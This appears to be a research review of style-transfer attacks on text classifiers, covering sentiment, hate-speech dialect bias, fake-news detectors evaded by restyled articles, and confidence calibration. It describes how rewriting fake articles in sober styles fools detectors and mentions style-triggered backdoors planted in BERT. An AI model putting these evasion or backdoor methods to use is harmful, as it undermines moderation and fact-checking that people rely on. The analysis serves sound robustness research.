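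The result is weaker evidence about style transfer, because the edits followed fixed rules and left the phrasing and vocabulary alone. Links are also partly content, and a spammer may need them. A classifier that only counts such features has little else to use, whereas GPT-4 can also use the sentence's meaning. Some automated graders that check AI systems' answers for safety also change their verdicts when only the presentation changes, so the problem isn't limited to simple classifiers.

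### How to separate the explanations

Having people judge randomly drawn rewrites, which the StyleAdv study did not do, would help here too. Researchers could then compare each model's accuracy on the rewrites that kept their label with its accuracy on the original reviews. If GPT-4 did equally well on both, its apparent weakness would come from rewrites that no longer matched their label.

STRAP's plain paraphrases would be another useful control, because errors on them can't come from biblical or Shakespearean wording. If accuracy on them were already low, the paraphrasing would be the cause.

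It is harder to tell whether errors come from unfamiliar wording or from the model treating style as a cue to the label, but the direction of the errors would help. Suppose researchers rewrite 100 positive and 100 negative reviews in biblical style, and raters confirm that every review kept its sentiment. A model that was only confused by the style might misclassify ten of each. If it took biblical language as a sign of praise, it might misclassify 20 of the negative reviews and none of the positive ones.

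However, a model might also default to one label whenever its confidence is low, so researchers would need to repeat the test in other styles. If biblical wording pushed predictions towards "positive" and tweet-style wording pushed them towards "negative", a single default label couldn't explain both shifts.

Further training on text without sentiment labels could also help distinguish whether a classifier misclassifies biblical reviews because their wording is unfamiliar or because it has learned to associate style with sentiment. Training it only to predict the next word of the King James Bible would make the wording familiar without directly teaching it anything about reviews. If its errors on biblical reviews then disappeared, unfamiliar wording would be the more likely explanation. Training it on equal numbers of positive and negative biblical reviews wouldn't separate the two explanations,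 because it would make the style familiar and also teach the classifier that style doesn't predict the label.

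## Is style independent of the label?

Whether style is independent of the label depends on the task. Rewriting a news report in plainer English shouldn't change its subject, but rewriting a formal letter casually makes it informal. Sentiment and hate speech fall in between. Qi and colleagues call style irrelevant to most classification tasks, but the works they cite don't support a claim that strong.

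### Where the premise comes from

Qi and colleagues base the claim on a definition of style as "independent from semantics". Krishna and colleagues more carefully describe style only as "distinct from the content". Two things can be distinct without being independent, as height and weight are, since tall people tend to weigh more.

Both groups cite the same two sources. One is DiMarco and Hirst's *A Computational Theory of Goal-Directed Style in Syntax* (1993), which calls style "an essential part of meaning" and rejects the idea that it is a "decorative veneer".

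DiMarco and Hirst begin with five translations of a verse from Matthew's Gospel in which a storm destroys a house. One ends "and great was the fall of it", while another ends plainly, with the house "completely ruined". They say that all five have "the same essential content", although some are more dramatic. So they accept that a writer can change the style and keep most of the content, which is all that style transfer needs. But they also say that a writer's choices of form convey "opinion, emotional affect, and interpersonal relationships", and opinion is what a sentiment classifier has to detect.

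The other source is Hovy's *Generating natural language under pragmatic constraints* (1987), an article about the goals behind a text and how they interact with grammar. Hovy's dissertation of the same title describes PAULINE, a program that writes different accounts of one event for different audiences. In that event, a 1986 protest at Yale University, students built a shantytown to make the university sell its investments in companies doing business in South Africa.

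PAULINE has separate settings for formality and opinion, which fits the premise of Qi and colleagues fairly well. Students "erected" the shantytown in the formal account and "put" it "up" in the colloquial one, and neither account takes a side. But the opinion setting also works partly through word choice. One version has "a large number of concerned students" building the shantytown, and another has "a few shiftless students" taking over the plaza. If style means word choice, changing the style here reverses the writer's attitude.

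A change meant to affect only formality can also change the attitude a text expresses. In *What Makes Language Formal?* (1987), Hovy rewrites Roosevelt's speech on the attack on Pearl Harbor step by step until it sounds informal. "A date which will live in infamy" becomes "We'll never forget this date", which no longer condemns anything, since people also never forget happy days. The rest of the speech still makes Roosevelt's attitude clear, but a classifier that received only this sentence would not have that evidence.

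The linguist Penelope Eckert (2008) goes further than either source. Krishna and colleagues cite her for the view that style and semantics are inseparable. Kang and Hovy's *Style is NOT a single variable* (2019) summarizes her as arguing that features of language point to a social group, and through it to traits that people stereotypically associate with that group. For instance, saying "goin'" may make a speaker seem relaxed to one listener and uneducated to another.

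If Eckert is right, no restyled sentence means exactly what the original meant, so none is a perfect paraphrase. The correct label can still stay the same, because it depends on only part of a text's meaning. The informal version of Roosevelt's speech, for example, is still about war. Restyling can change the correct label only in tasks where the label depends on the part of the meaning that style conveys.

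### Three ways style can relate to a label

A text has content C, style S and true label Y. Qi and colleagues need Y to depend on C alone. Even if it does, S may predict Y in the data, because people may tend to write about some things in a certain style. The table separates these possibilities.

| Relation | What determines the true label | Does style predict the label in the data? |
|---|---|---|
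| Neutral style | Content alone: Y = f(C) | No: P(Y given S) = P(Y) |
| Correlated style | Content alone: Y = f(C) | Yes: P(Y given S) ≠ P(Y) |
| Defining style | Content and style together: Y = f(C, S) | Usually |

Here P(Y given S) is the share of texts in style S that have label Y, and P(Y) is the share among all texts.

Suppose a rewrite changes the style, keeps the content perfectly, and flips the classifier's prediction from right to wrong according to the original label. What the flip proves depends on how style is related to the label.

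If style is independent of the label, a classifier that changes its prediction when only the style changes has made a mistake. The training data contain no link between that style and a label, so unfamiliar wording is a likely cause. Even so, a good classifier can't ignore style, because style affects what individual words mean. For example, "This film is sick" is praise in slang but probably a complaint in a formal review.

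If style is correlated with the label, a classifier that changes its prediction after style transfer is still making a mistake, but it may be relying on a pattern that its training rewarded. That pattern holds in ordinary text, but an attacker can break it by changing the style.

If style helps define the label, a changed prediction doesn't prove that the classifier made a mistake. The true label may have changed with the style, in which case the new prediction is correct. Researchers need to have readers label the rewritten text before counting the change as a successful attack.

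### How a style cue can work well and then fail

Style can be correlated with the label in fake news detection. A sensational style doesn't make an article's claims false, but fake articles might be sensational more often than real ones. Suppose 80 of 100 fake articles and 20 of 100 real ones are sensational. A classifier that uses only style, labeling sensational articles fake and the rest real, classifies 80 fake and 80 real articles correctly.

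Now suppose that an editor changes only the style. The table shows what happens to the same classifier.

| Change to the articles | Fake articles correct | Real articles correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 80 | 80% |
| Every article made neutral | 0 | 100 | 50% |
| Only the fake articles made neutral | 0 | 80 | 40% |
| Sensational articles made neutral and neutral ones sensational | 20 | 20 | 20% |
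| All fake articles made neutral, all real ones sensational | 0 | 0 | 0% |

When the two classes exchange styles, so that 20% of fake and 80% of real articles are sensational, accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, even though no claim in any article has changed. The attack success rate is 100%, because the classifier now misclassifies every article it originally got right. A forger needs only the change in the third row, which gets all the fake articles past the classifier.

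Real classifiers also use content, but a style cue can still decide the outcome. In this example, a sensational style is four times as common among fake articles as among real ones (80% against 20%), and a neutral style is four times as common among real ones. Suppose that the facts in a particular real article are the kind found three times as often in real articles as in fake ones. If there are equally many real and fake articles, and the two kinds of evidence are independent within each class, the odds that the article is fake are

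- in a neutral style, 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, or a probability of about 8%;
- in a sensational style, 1/3 × 4 = 4/3, or a probability of about 57%.

A classifier that weighs all the evidence correctly will therefore call the article real in one style and fake in the other. On ordinary articles, no other classifier with the same evidence would make fewer mistakes on average. The change in its answer shows only that the content gave weaker evidence than the style. If the content had favoured "real" by more than four to one, the style couldn't have changed the answer.

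Qi and colleagues' backdoor experiments show that language models learn such cues when the training data contain them. In almost all of these experiments, restyling a new text produced the planted label more than 90% of the time. Their probe showed only that BERT could recognise the styles.

The backdoor experiments are still an extreme case. They used the style the model could detect most easily, and added a second training task that required it to recognise restyled texts. An ordinary film-review classifier has neither advantage, and any correlation between style and sentiment in its training data is probably much weaker.

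A real rewriting system may also change an article's claims while making it less sensational. If "this drug cures cancer" becomes "this drug may help some cancer patients", a false claim may have become a true one. An article's truth depends only on its content, but hedges such as "may" and "some" are part of that content and also make the text sound sober.

News topic is the label closest to being independent of style. PAULINE's formal and colloquial accounts are both about a protest at Yale, and it is hard to think of a purely stylistic change that would turn either into a sports report. Some correlation between style and topic is still likely, since match reports and company reports tend to be phrased differently. Even so, if a faithful paraphrase changes a topic classifier's prediction, the classifier has made a mistake.

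### Sentiment

In film reviews, sentiment is partly tied to style. A reviewer can express the same verdict in many styles, but people also choose a tone that suits their opinion, and some opinions are recognisable only from the tone.

Kang and Hovy looked for such links in a million tweets. They trained a model to recognise 15 kinds of style, counting politeness, formality, humour and even sentiment as styles. For each tweet, the model estimated the probability of 53 attributes, such as "polite" or "positive", and the researchers measured how strongly each pair of attributes correlated.

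| | Polite | Impolite |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Negative | 0.17 | 0.63 |

Positive tweets tended to be polite and negative ones impolite. A sentiment classifier trained on text like this could learn to treat rudeness as evidence of a negative opinion, and might then misread a rude compliment or a polite complaint.

The ranking of the four pairs is more informative than the exact values, which are hard to interpret. If a tweet's probabilities of being polite and impolite added up to 1, an ordinary correlation of 0.58 between "positive" and "polite" would require a correlation of −0.58 between "positive" and "impolite", but the table has 0.21. Kang and Hovy say they combined correlation coefficients with a measure of distance, which may explain the difference.

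A model also predicted the attributes, and it wasn't very good at predicting politeness. It had an F1 score of 71 out of 100 on a politeness test set, compared with 97 for sentiment. If the model partly confused politeness with friendliness, the two would seem more closely linked than they are. Kang and Hovy repeated the analysis on texts labelled by people and found similar tendencies, but had too few texts for statistical significance. They also warn that their correlations don't show causation.

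A second experiment supports the ranking. Kang and Hovy had GPT-2 write text with each combination of politeness and sentiment, and asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how well the output suited the requested styles. The average scores were 3.11 for positive and polite, 2.89 for negative and impolite, 2.52 for negative and polite, and 2.45 for positive and impolite. The model therefore did worse on the combinations that seem rarer in human writing.

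A style transfer system may change one style when it changes another, a problem Kang and Hovy call "style drift." For example, a system that learned politeness from mostly friendly sentences might make a harsh review friendlier as well as more polite, which would change the label in a sentiment task.

Whether wording helps define the label also depends on how fine-grained the label is. "Dreadful" and "disappointing" both make a review negative, but the first might indicate one star and the second two. Softening the language can therefore change a review's star rating without changing its positive-or-negative label. In a mixed review, even slightly softening a complaint may change the positive-or-negative label too.

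Irony is harder still. "Just what the world needed, another vampire film" is a complaint, but its literal paraphrase, "The world needed another vampire film", is praise. The writer's opinion is part of the content, but only the mocking tone reveals it, so a system that removes style first, as STRAP does, may be unable to recover the opinion.

People find sarcasm hard to judge. When Kang and Hovy had five people label each of 500 texts, agreement was 0.81 for sentiment but only 0.38 for sarcasm, where 1 is perfect. An ironic review may therefore have no agreed true label for a rewrite to preserve.

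### Dialect and hate speech

The best evidence that style can predict a label comes from research on African American English (AAE), a dialect common among, but not limited to, African Americans. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective, a public tool that scores how toxic a text is, gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6%. To speakers of AAE, both sentences are harmless and mean the same thing.

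Sap and colleagues examined two collections of tweets that researchers often use to train hate-speech classifiers. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its words and calculated how strongly the estimate correlated with crowdworkers' labels.

| Collection | Label | Correlation with AAE |
|---|---|---|
| About 25,000 tweets | Hate speech | −0.06 |
| | Offensive | 0.42 |
| | Neither | −0.41 |
| About 100,000 tweets | Hateful | 0.14 |
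| | Abusive | 0.36 |
| | Spam | −0.10 |
| | None of these | −0.31 |

The correlation is much stronger for "offensive" and "abusive" than for "hate speech" and "hateful". One plausible reason is that annotators can call a tweet offensive for swearing alone, whereas hate speech has to attack a group of people. Style may therefore be strongly correlated with one label and almost unrelated to another in the same dataset.

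Classifiers trained on these tweets learned the association. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the first classifier classified 46.3% of those in AAE as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in "white-aligned" English (the dialect model's term for English typical of white users). For the "abusive" label in the larger collection, the figures were 26.0% and 4.5%.

Overall accuracy hides this problem. The first classifier was right on 94.3% of the AAE tweets and 87.5% of the white-aligned ones. If annotators had labelled nearly all of the AAE tweets offensive, a classifier could score well on them by calling almost all of them offensive, and still be wrong about many of the harmless ones.

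The pattern also appeared outside the training collections. Among tweets by people who had stated their race, the first classifier was 1.5 times as likely to label those by African Americans as offensive. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) trained classifiers on five collections of tweets, and all five were substantially more likely to label tweets in AAE as abusive.

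### Is the dialect evidence, or are the labels wrong?

A correlation alone can't show whether the annotators were biased or the AAE tweets really were more offensive. Sap and colleagues state their assumption that tweets are, on average, equally toxic across dialects. They say that checking this would require a deep understanding of social norms about swearing.

The way researchers collected the tweets may explain part of the correlation. For the smaller collection, they began with 1,000 terms from a database of hate speech. Some terms that outsiders use as insults are friendly among group members, so a search for them would find many harmless tweets in AAE as well as abuse. The same words could then raise both the estimate of AAE and the chance of an "offensive" label.

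An experiment by Sap and colleagues gives better evidence about the annotators. They asked crowdworkers whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone. Some workers saw only the tweet, others also saw its estimated dialect, and a third group was asked to consider the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, 42.5% of answers were "yes" when workers saw only the tweet, 33.1% when they also saw the dialect, and 30.1% when they were asked to consider race.

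The text was the same each time, so neither its content nor its style can explain the change. The answers also depended on what the workers knew about the author. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may just have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Three-quarters of the workers described themselves as white, and a different group might have answered differently from the start.

Later research also suggests that annotators' beliefs affect the labels. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews evidence that people who score higher on a scale of racist beliefs are more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. It also describes a 2021 study by Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, in which a toxicity-scoring service rated the accounts of many prominent drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

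One interpretation of these findings is that offensiveness depends only on what a tweet says. Dialect is then a style that correlates with the label, partly because of the annotators' mistakes. In that case, a classifier that changes its prediction when someone rewrites a harmless African American English tweet in another dialect has learned the annotators' bias.

But offensiveness may also depend on who is speaking to whom. A reclaimed insult can be friendly from one speaker and hostile from another, and readers guess who the speaker is partly from dialect. On this view, style helps define the label, but AAE can make a word less offensive, while the classifiers are biased toward rating it as more offensive. A rewrite that kept the word and removed the dialect could turn a harmless tweet into one that readers would reasonably find offensive.

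Results from attempts to remove the bias fit the first interpretation a little better. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier to detect toxic language while discouraging it from using signs of AAE. This classifier wrongly flagged far fewer AAE texts and detected hate speech nearly as well as one trained without this constraint. So the signs of dialect contributed little to overall performance. This doesn't settle the matter, because the test labels came from the same kind of annotators.

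The dialect estimates have limits too. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) calls recognising dialect from written text "tricky and contended". Sap and colleagues used a model trained on tweets with known locations and census data on race, and its estimates correlated at only 0.21 with users' own statements that they were African American. Part of the gap is expected, because many African Americans don't always write in AAE, or don't use it at all. Figures for a dialect therefore can't stand in for figures about a group of people.

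This complicates StyleAdv's results on hate speech. Its five styles don't include AAE, but biblical or poetic language also changes who seems to be speaking and how serious they seem. If a threat is rewritten as mock scripture, some readers may no longer take it as a threat, even though its literal content is the same.

### When style is the label or the evidence for it

In formality classification, the style is the label, so a classifier that changes its answer from "informal" to "formal" after a successful formality transfer is working properly. Counting this change as a successful attack would measure the classifier's accuracy.

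Politeness also depends on wording, but the relationship between writer and reader matters too. Hovy's rules for PAULINE select colloquial language for friends and more formal language for strangers, and reverse the choice if the aim is to annoy the reader. They do this because excessive formality towards a friend seems cold, while informality in the wrong place seems cheeky. The same sentence can therefore be polite in one e-mail and rude in another, and a classifier that sees only the sentence can't always classify it correctly.

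A classifier may even use content as a cue for a style label. When Kang and Hovy used their politeness classifier to steer GPT-2, the output was full of technical terms such as "3D" and "bugs". They attribute this to the training data, which came from a website for programming questions. Changing only the topic could flip such a classifier's prediction, whereas a style transfer attack tries to flip it by changing only the style.

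Authorship is a fact about a text's history, and neither content nor style determines it. But authors have writing habits, so style is often the best available evidence of who wrote a text, and a classifier trained to ignore style would have little to use.

*StyleDecipher* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to detect machine-written text. It has a language model rewrite the text, then measures how much the wording changes, using shared word sequences, edit distance and a comparison of vectors. A classifier uses these measurements to decide whether a person or a machine wrote the original. Li and colleagues report that the detector withstands adversarial changes, and say that earlier detectors were vulnerable to paraphrasing.

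For such a detector, the effect of restyling on the true label depends on whether a person or a machine wrote the original text. If a style transfer system rewrites a machine-written essay, the result is still machine-written, and a detector that now labels it "human" is wrong. But if the system rewrites a person's essay, a machine has chosen the final wording, so a detector that changes its label from "human" to "machine" may well be right. An attack success rate that combined both directions would mix real evasions with correct labels.

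### What to show before calling a rewrite label-preserving

Researchers first need to say what the label means and whose judgement decides it. "Offensive" could mean offensive to the average crowdworker, to the person addressed, or to people who speak the author's dialect. A change of style might alter the label under one of these definitions but not another.

Researchers can test whether style affects the label when the content stays the same. People could write each text in two styles, checking that the facts and opinions match, and separate panels could label each version without seeing the other. Because readers sometimes disagree even about the same text, the comparison needs a baseline. Suppose two panels agree on 92% of reviews when they read the same version and 90% when they read different versions. The change of style would account for about two points of disagreement. If agreement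 between versions fell to 75%, style would clearly matter to the label.

The researchers should calculate these figures separately for each style and each label. Biblical language might preserve the sentiment of favourable reviews while making unfavourable ones sound less serious, and an average could hide this.

Passing this test would show that a perfect change of style preserves the label, but not that a particular system makes perfect changes. To show that, people have to judge a large random sample of the system's output. If raters check 60 rewrites and find that all of them kept their label, the true failure rate could still be nearly 5%. At that rate, most 50-query searches would include at least one rewrite that changed the label, so the sentences that the attack returns need to be checked separately.

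To explain a valid flip, researchers also need to check whether style predicts the labels in the victim classifier's training data. They can do this by training a simple classifier on style features alone, such as sentence length, punctuation and function words. If it does better than guessing, the victim classifier may have learned style as a cue. If it doesn't, unfamiliar wording is the more likely explanation, although the chosen features may have missed the aspect of style that mattered.

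## How do fake-news detectors respond when articles are restyled?

Fake-news detectors can become much less accurate when a language model rewrites real articles in the style of tabloids and fake ones in the style of mainstream outlets. The loss depends on the articles and the detector. RoBERTa's score fell from 82.12 to 52.47 out of 100 on one collection of articles, but only from 74.05 to 71.00 on another. Many of the errors seem to be real articles that the detector now labels as fake, although the usual worry is that fake articles will pass as serious journalism.

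### Rewriting articles in a publisher's style

Wu, Guo and Hooi (2024), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, told GPT-3.5 to rewrite each test article "using the style of" a named publisher. They produced these fixed rewrites without consulting any detector. One fake article claims that cannabis oil is an effective treatment for cancer. RoBERTa labelled the original fake but two restyled versions real.

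The articles came from three collections, each half real and half fake.

| Collection | Subject | Articles | Test articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | Politics | 450 | 90 (the most recent) |
| GossipCop | Celebrity gossip | 7,916 | 1,584 (the most recent) |
| LUN (Labeled Unreliable News) | Politics | 7,500 | 1,500 (a random fifth) |

The fake articles in LUN are satire, hoaxes and propaganda in equal numbers.

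Combining two tabloid styles for the real articles with two mainstream styles for the fake ones gives four test sets. The last three columns show RoBERTa's score on each set.

| Test set | Real articles rewritten as | Fake articles rewritten as | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 87.40 | 74.05 | 82.12 |
| A | *National Enquirer* | CNN | 76.17 | 71.00 | 52.47 |
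| B | *National Enquirer* | *The New York Times* | 74.95 | 70.47 | 53.62 |
| C | *The Sun* | CNN | 78.28 | 72.56 | 68.31 |
| D | *The Sun* | *The New York Times* | 77.05 | 72.02 | 69.46 |

The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for finding real and fake articles. When the two classes are the same size, random guessing scores about 50, and giving every article the same label scores 33.3. A score below 33.3 then means that more than half of the labels are wrong.

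Wu and colleagues tested 13 detectors. The first four in the table below are networks designed mainly for fake news. The next six are general language models trained further on the task, some with extra techniques. The last three are large language models given only an instruction and the article. Each cell shows the score on the original articles, then the score on set A.

| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
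|---|---|---|---|
| dEFEND (text only) | 82.59 → 70.44 | 70.74 → 66.40 | 80.92 → 61.76 |
| SAFE (text only) | 79.85 → 71.11 | 70.64 → 67.71 | 79.46 → 66.34 |
| SentGCN | 80.77 → 66.95 | 69.29 → 63.70 | 79.66 → 63.01 |
| DualEmo | 87.76 → 72.42 | 75.36 → 69.47 | 81.52 → 56.55 |
| BERT | 84.99 → 72.31 | 74.50 → 68.98 | 80.96 → 56.35 |
| RoBERTa | 87.40 → 76.17 | 74.05 → 71.00 | 82.12 → 52.47 |
| DeBERTa | 86.30 → 74.57 | 73.80 → 70.95 | 83.67 → 53.33 |
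| UDA | 87.74 → 77.60 | 74.22 → 69.68 | 82.94 → 62.23 |
| PET | 85.51 → 74.49 | 74.63 → 71.55 | 83.66 → 52.58 |
| KPT | 87.70 → 74.44 | 74.23 → 71.60 | 84.06 → 52.23 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.61 → 42.13 | 56.30 → 39.59 | 79.97 → 59.63 |
| InstructGPT | 64.59 → 43.90 | 50.38 → 41.25 | 68.16 → 56.77 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 63.15 → 33.24 | 53.54 → 25.79 | 70.97 → 32.64 |

Every detector did worse on restyled articles in all three collections. The ten trained detectors lost an average of 12 points on PolitiFact, 4 on GossipCop and 24 on LUN. The three untrained models lost 26, 18 and 23. LLaMA2-13B had the largest single loss, 38.33 points on LUN, and was wrong more often than right on set A of every collection.

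### Why the losses on LUN are so large

Wu and colleagues attribute the trained detectors' large drops in performance on LUN to the dataset's writing styles. Satire, hoaxes and propaganda each have a distinctive style, so a detector trained on LUN can learn style as a cue, which the attack then reverses.

They also say that LUN's training and test sets have no publishers in common, so a detector that has learned individual publishers' styles can't use that knowledge even on the unaltered test articles. This claim is hard to reconcile with their statement that they split LUN at random, which would normally put articles by the same publisher in both sets.

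The explanation based on types of fake news doesn't depend on the split, and other evidence supports it. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to make articles formal or informal, so that each tone went with one label in training and the other in testing. The worked example in the last section swaps styles in the same way. BERT's average accuracy over 16 datasets fell from 78.1% to 8.8%. Two untrained language models changed by less than three percentage points, but they started at only 53.9% and 58.8%, so they had little accuracy to lose.

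LLaMA2-13B was not trained on LUN, so its loss needs another explanation. The untrained models' average losses are fairly similar across the three collections, whereas the trained detectors lost six times as much on LUN as on GossipCop. This would fit with the trained detectors having learned style cues from each collection, while the untrained models may have picked up a general association between sensational writing and falsehood.

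Despite the small losses on GossipCop, detectors trained on it can be vulnerable to other kinds of restyling. Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026), in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, made real articles negative in tone and fake ones positive. RoBERTa's score on GossipCop fell from the same starting score of 74.05 to 57.96, a loss of 16 points instead of 3.

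### Did the claims survive the rewriting?

In an appendix, Wu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 summarise the central claim of one version of an article and then judge whether the other version supported it.

On GossipCop, the original article supported the rewrite's central claim in 86.20% of pairs, and the rewrite supported the original's in 89.17%. On LUN, the figures were 89.22% and 87.53%. Some pairs may have had support in only one direction, so the share with support in both could be as low as 75% on GossipCop and 77% on LUN.

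This check gives limited support for the attack results because it covered a different set of rewrites. Wu and colleagues made the objective-toned rewrites in the appendix to train their own defence, SheepDog. They report no check of the tabloid versions, which seem more likely to exaggerate. GPT-3.5 did the rewriting, summarising and judging, and no human readers checked for mistakes.

A comparison of central claims can also miss changes in detail. In one fake article that the paper prints in full, the original describes a party as one incident in "a string of wild behavior" by a politician's daughter. The objective version is harder to call false, because it says only that her behaviour "has attracted attention" and adds "allegedly" to a claim about drug use.

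Later studies did use human readers. Tahmasebi and colleagues had a misinformation expert compare 30 rewritten articles with their originals. All ten neutral rewrites kept the facts, but three of the ten negative ones didn't, mostly because the model had made quotations negative. In *MANTIS* (2026), two annotators agreed that 58 of 60 rewrites by newer models preserved the factual claims. With a sample of 60, the true share could be from 89% to 99%.

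Researchers can also check directly whether the original true or false label still applies after a rewrite, without requiring every detail to survive. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) covers single claims that a language model rewrote with persuasion techniques. For the 15 techniques the researchers kept, fewer than 1.5% of the rewrites turned a true claim false or a false one true. A single claim is much easier to preserve than a whole article, so this figure can't replace the missing check on the tabloid rewrites.

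### Wrong answers with high confidence

A detector that is often wrong can still be useful if it is less confident when it is likely to be wrong, because people can then review the doubtful cases. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, tested this with the restyled articles from Wu and colleagues. They used three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, without training them on the task.

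A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. When it reports 90% confidence, for example, it should be right about 90% of the time. To measure the mismatch, Singh and colleagues sorted the answers into ten confidence ranges, or bins. The expected calibration error is

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|, summed over the ten bins,

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and n is the total. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with 95% confidence, and gets 40 right. All the answers are in one bin, and the calibration error is |0.40 − 0.95| = 0.55. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0.

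The models had to answer A or B, where one letter meant real and the other fake. The researchers varied which letter meant "real" from article to article, because language models tend to answer A whatever the question. The letters kept the same meanings across an article and its rewrites.

In the next table, "average" is the mean accuracy over the four restyled test sets, and "worst" is the lowest of the four accuracies. The averages and final calibration errors are calculated from the ratios and changes that the paper reports.

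| Model | Collection | Original accuracy | Average | Worst | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | PolitiFact | 74.4% | 44.9% | 33.3% | 0.120 → 0.386 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | LUN | 86.9% | 48.6% | 37.1% | 0.016 → 0.335 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | GossipCop | 59.6% | 36.7% | 32.8% | 0.173 → 0.451 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PolitiFact | 76.7% | 43.3% | 32.2% | 0.182 → 0.535 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LUN | 88.7% | 53.3% | 40.7% | 0.070 → 0.403 |
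| Qwen2.5-7B | GossipCop | 62.3% | 36.2% | 31.4% | 0.289 → 0.558 |
| Mistral-7B | PolitiFact | 74.4% | 51.6% | 36.7% | 0.075 → 0.330 |
| Mistral-7B | LUN | 77.3% | 50.6% | 40.3% | 0.048 → 0.302 |
| Mistral-7B | GossipCop | 58.5% | 40.4% | 35.7% | 0.176 → 0.404 |

When articles were restyled, the detectors' average accuracy fell to between 56% and 69% of its original value. On the worst set, accuracy was below the 50% expected from random guessing in all nine cases, by more than sampling error could explain.

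Singh and colleagues describe the models as accurate and largely well calibrated on the original articles. That description fits LUN but is too generous for GossipCop, where the models were right only about 60% of the time and were overconfident even before restyling.

### Reading the answer layer by layer

The researchers also looked at how each answer formed inside the models. A language model passes a text through a stack of layers, 32 in LLaMA and Mistral and 28 in Qwen, and normally only the last layer's result becomes a word. A technique called the logit lens applies the final output step to an earlier layer's result, to estimate which word the model would produce if it stopped there. In symbols,

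p = softmax(W · LN(h)),

where h is the model's internal state after the chosen layer, LN rescales it, W turns it into a score for every word, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of the top word serves as the model's confidence.

On original articles, accuracy was close to zero until about layer 22 of 32, below the 50% expected from guessing, because the most likely word at that stage was often an ordinary word instead of A or B. The answer then appeared, the model briefly became overconfident, and the last few layers lowered its confidence towards its accuracy.

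On restyled articles, the answer appeared at about the same depth in the network as on the originals, but accuracy leveled off at or below 50% while confidence stayed near 95%. The correction that usually occurs in the last layers failed. This shows where in the network the problem appears, but not what causes it. Because confidence stayed high, a system that sends only low-confidence articles to human reviewers would miss many of these errors.

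### Sensational rewrites do most of the damage

In the attack sets, real articles become sensational and fake ones become sober, so it is hard to tell which change lowers the detectors' performance. Singh and colleagues therefore ran a second test on the training articles. GPT-3.5 had rewritten these in four tones, giving both real and fake articles sober versions ("objective and professional" or "neutral") and emotional ones ("sensational" or "emotionally triggering").

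Sober rewriting changed the calibration error by −0.026 to +0.100, and on GossipCop it raised accuracy by about 2%. Emotional rewriting raised the calibration error by 0.216 to 0.404 and cut accuracy to 58–83% of its original value. The ranges for the two styles don't overlap in any of the nine combinations of model and collection.

A forger who wants to fool a detector would make a fake article sound sober, but doing so did little harm here. This result fits poorly with the idea that disguised fake news is the main danger. The researchers suggest that sensational rewriting makes all articles look fake. If a model that was 87% accurate began to call everything fake, its accuracy would fall to 50%, or 0.58 of its original value, the bottom of the observed range.

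The four attack sets also suggest that the choice of tabloid strongly affects detector performance. Sets A and C contain the same fake articles and differ only in which tabloid GPT-3.5 imitated for the real ones. On LUN, LLaMA-3-8B classified about 37% of set A and 59% of set C correctly. Since real articles make up half of each set, its accuracy on them must have been about 44 percentage points higher when they imitated *The Sun* than when they imitated the *National Enquirer*. Changing the tabloid also shifted RoBERTa's LUN score by about 16 points, while changing CNN to *The New York Times* shifted it by about 1.

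The second comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because CNN and *The New York Times* both write in a sober style, and GPT-3.5's imitations of them may be very similar. Fake articles in either style could fool the detector equally often, so its score would hardly change between the two sets.

At least 26% of the disguised fakes passed as real. At 37% accuracy, the model could have labelled at most 74% of the fakes correctly, and only if it had got every real article wrong.

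### Counting the two kinds of error separately

Singh and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they don't report errors separately for real and fake articles. This matters especially for the sober rewrites. If these led the model to label some fake articles as real, and to correctly label an equal number of real articles it had previously called fake, overall accuracy would stay the same even though forgers would benefit.

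Tahmasebi and colleagues did count the errors separately for a similar model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, after rewriting every test article in a positive, a negative and a neutral tone. The table shows their combined counts for GossipCop, which has 792 test articles of each kind.

| Version | Real articles labelled real | Fake articles labelled fake | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 633 (79.9%) | 267 (33.7%) | 56.8% |
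| Positive | 391 (49.4%) | 438 (55.3%) | 52.3% |
| Negative | 361 (45.6%) | 505 (63.8%) | 54.7% |
| Neutral | 630 (79.5%) | 201 (25.4%) | 52.5% |

All three rewrites lowered accuracy by only two to five points, but they had very different effects on real and fake articles. Emotional rewriting, whether positive or negative, made the model label many more articles as fake, while neutral rewriting made it miss more fakes. Of the 267 fake articles the model had originally detected, it labeled 128 (48%) as real after neutral rewriting, compared with 26 after positive rewriting and 34 after negative rewriting. On PolitiFact, it labeled 10 of the 22 originally detected fakes as real after neutral rewriting.

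So disguise works against this model, and averaging over both classes can hide the effect. The results partly contradict those of Singh and colleagues, since the neutral version had the lowest macro-F1 of the three. But a positive or negative tone isn't the same as a sensational one, and the model was poor at spotting fakes even before the articles were restyled.

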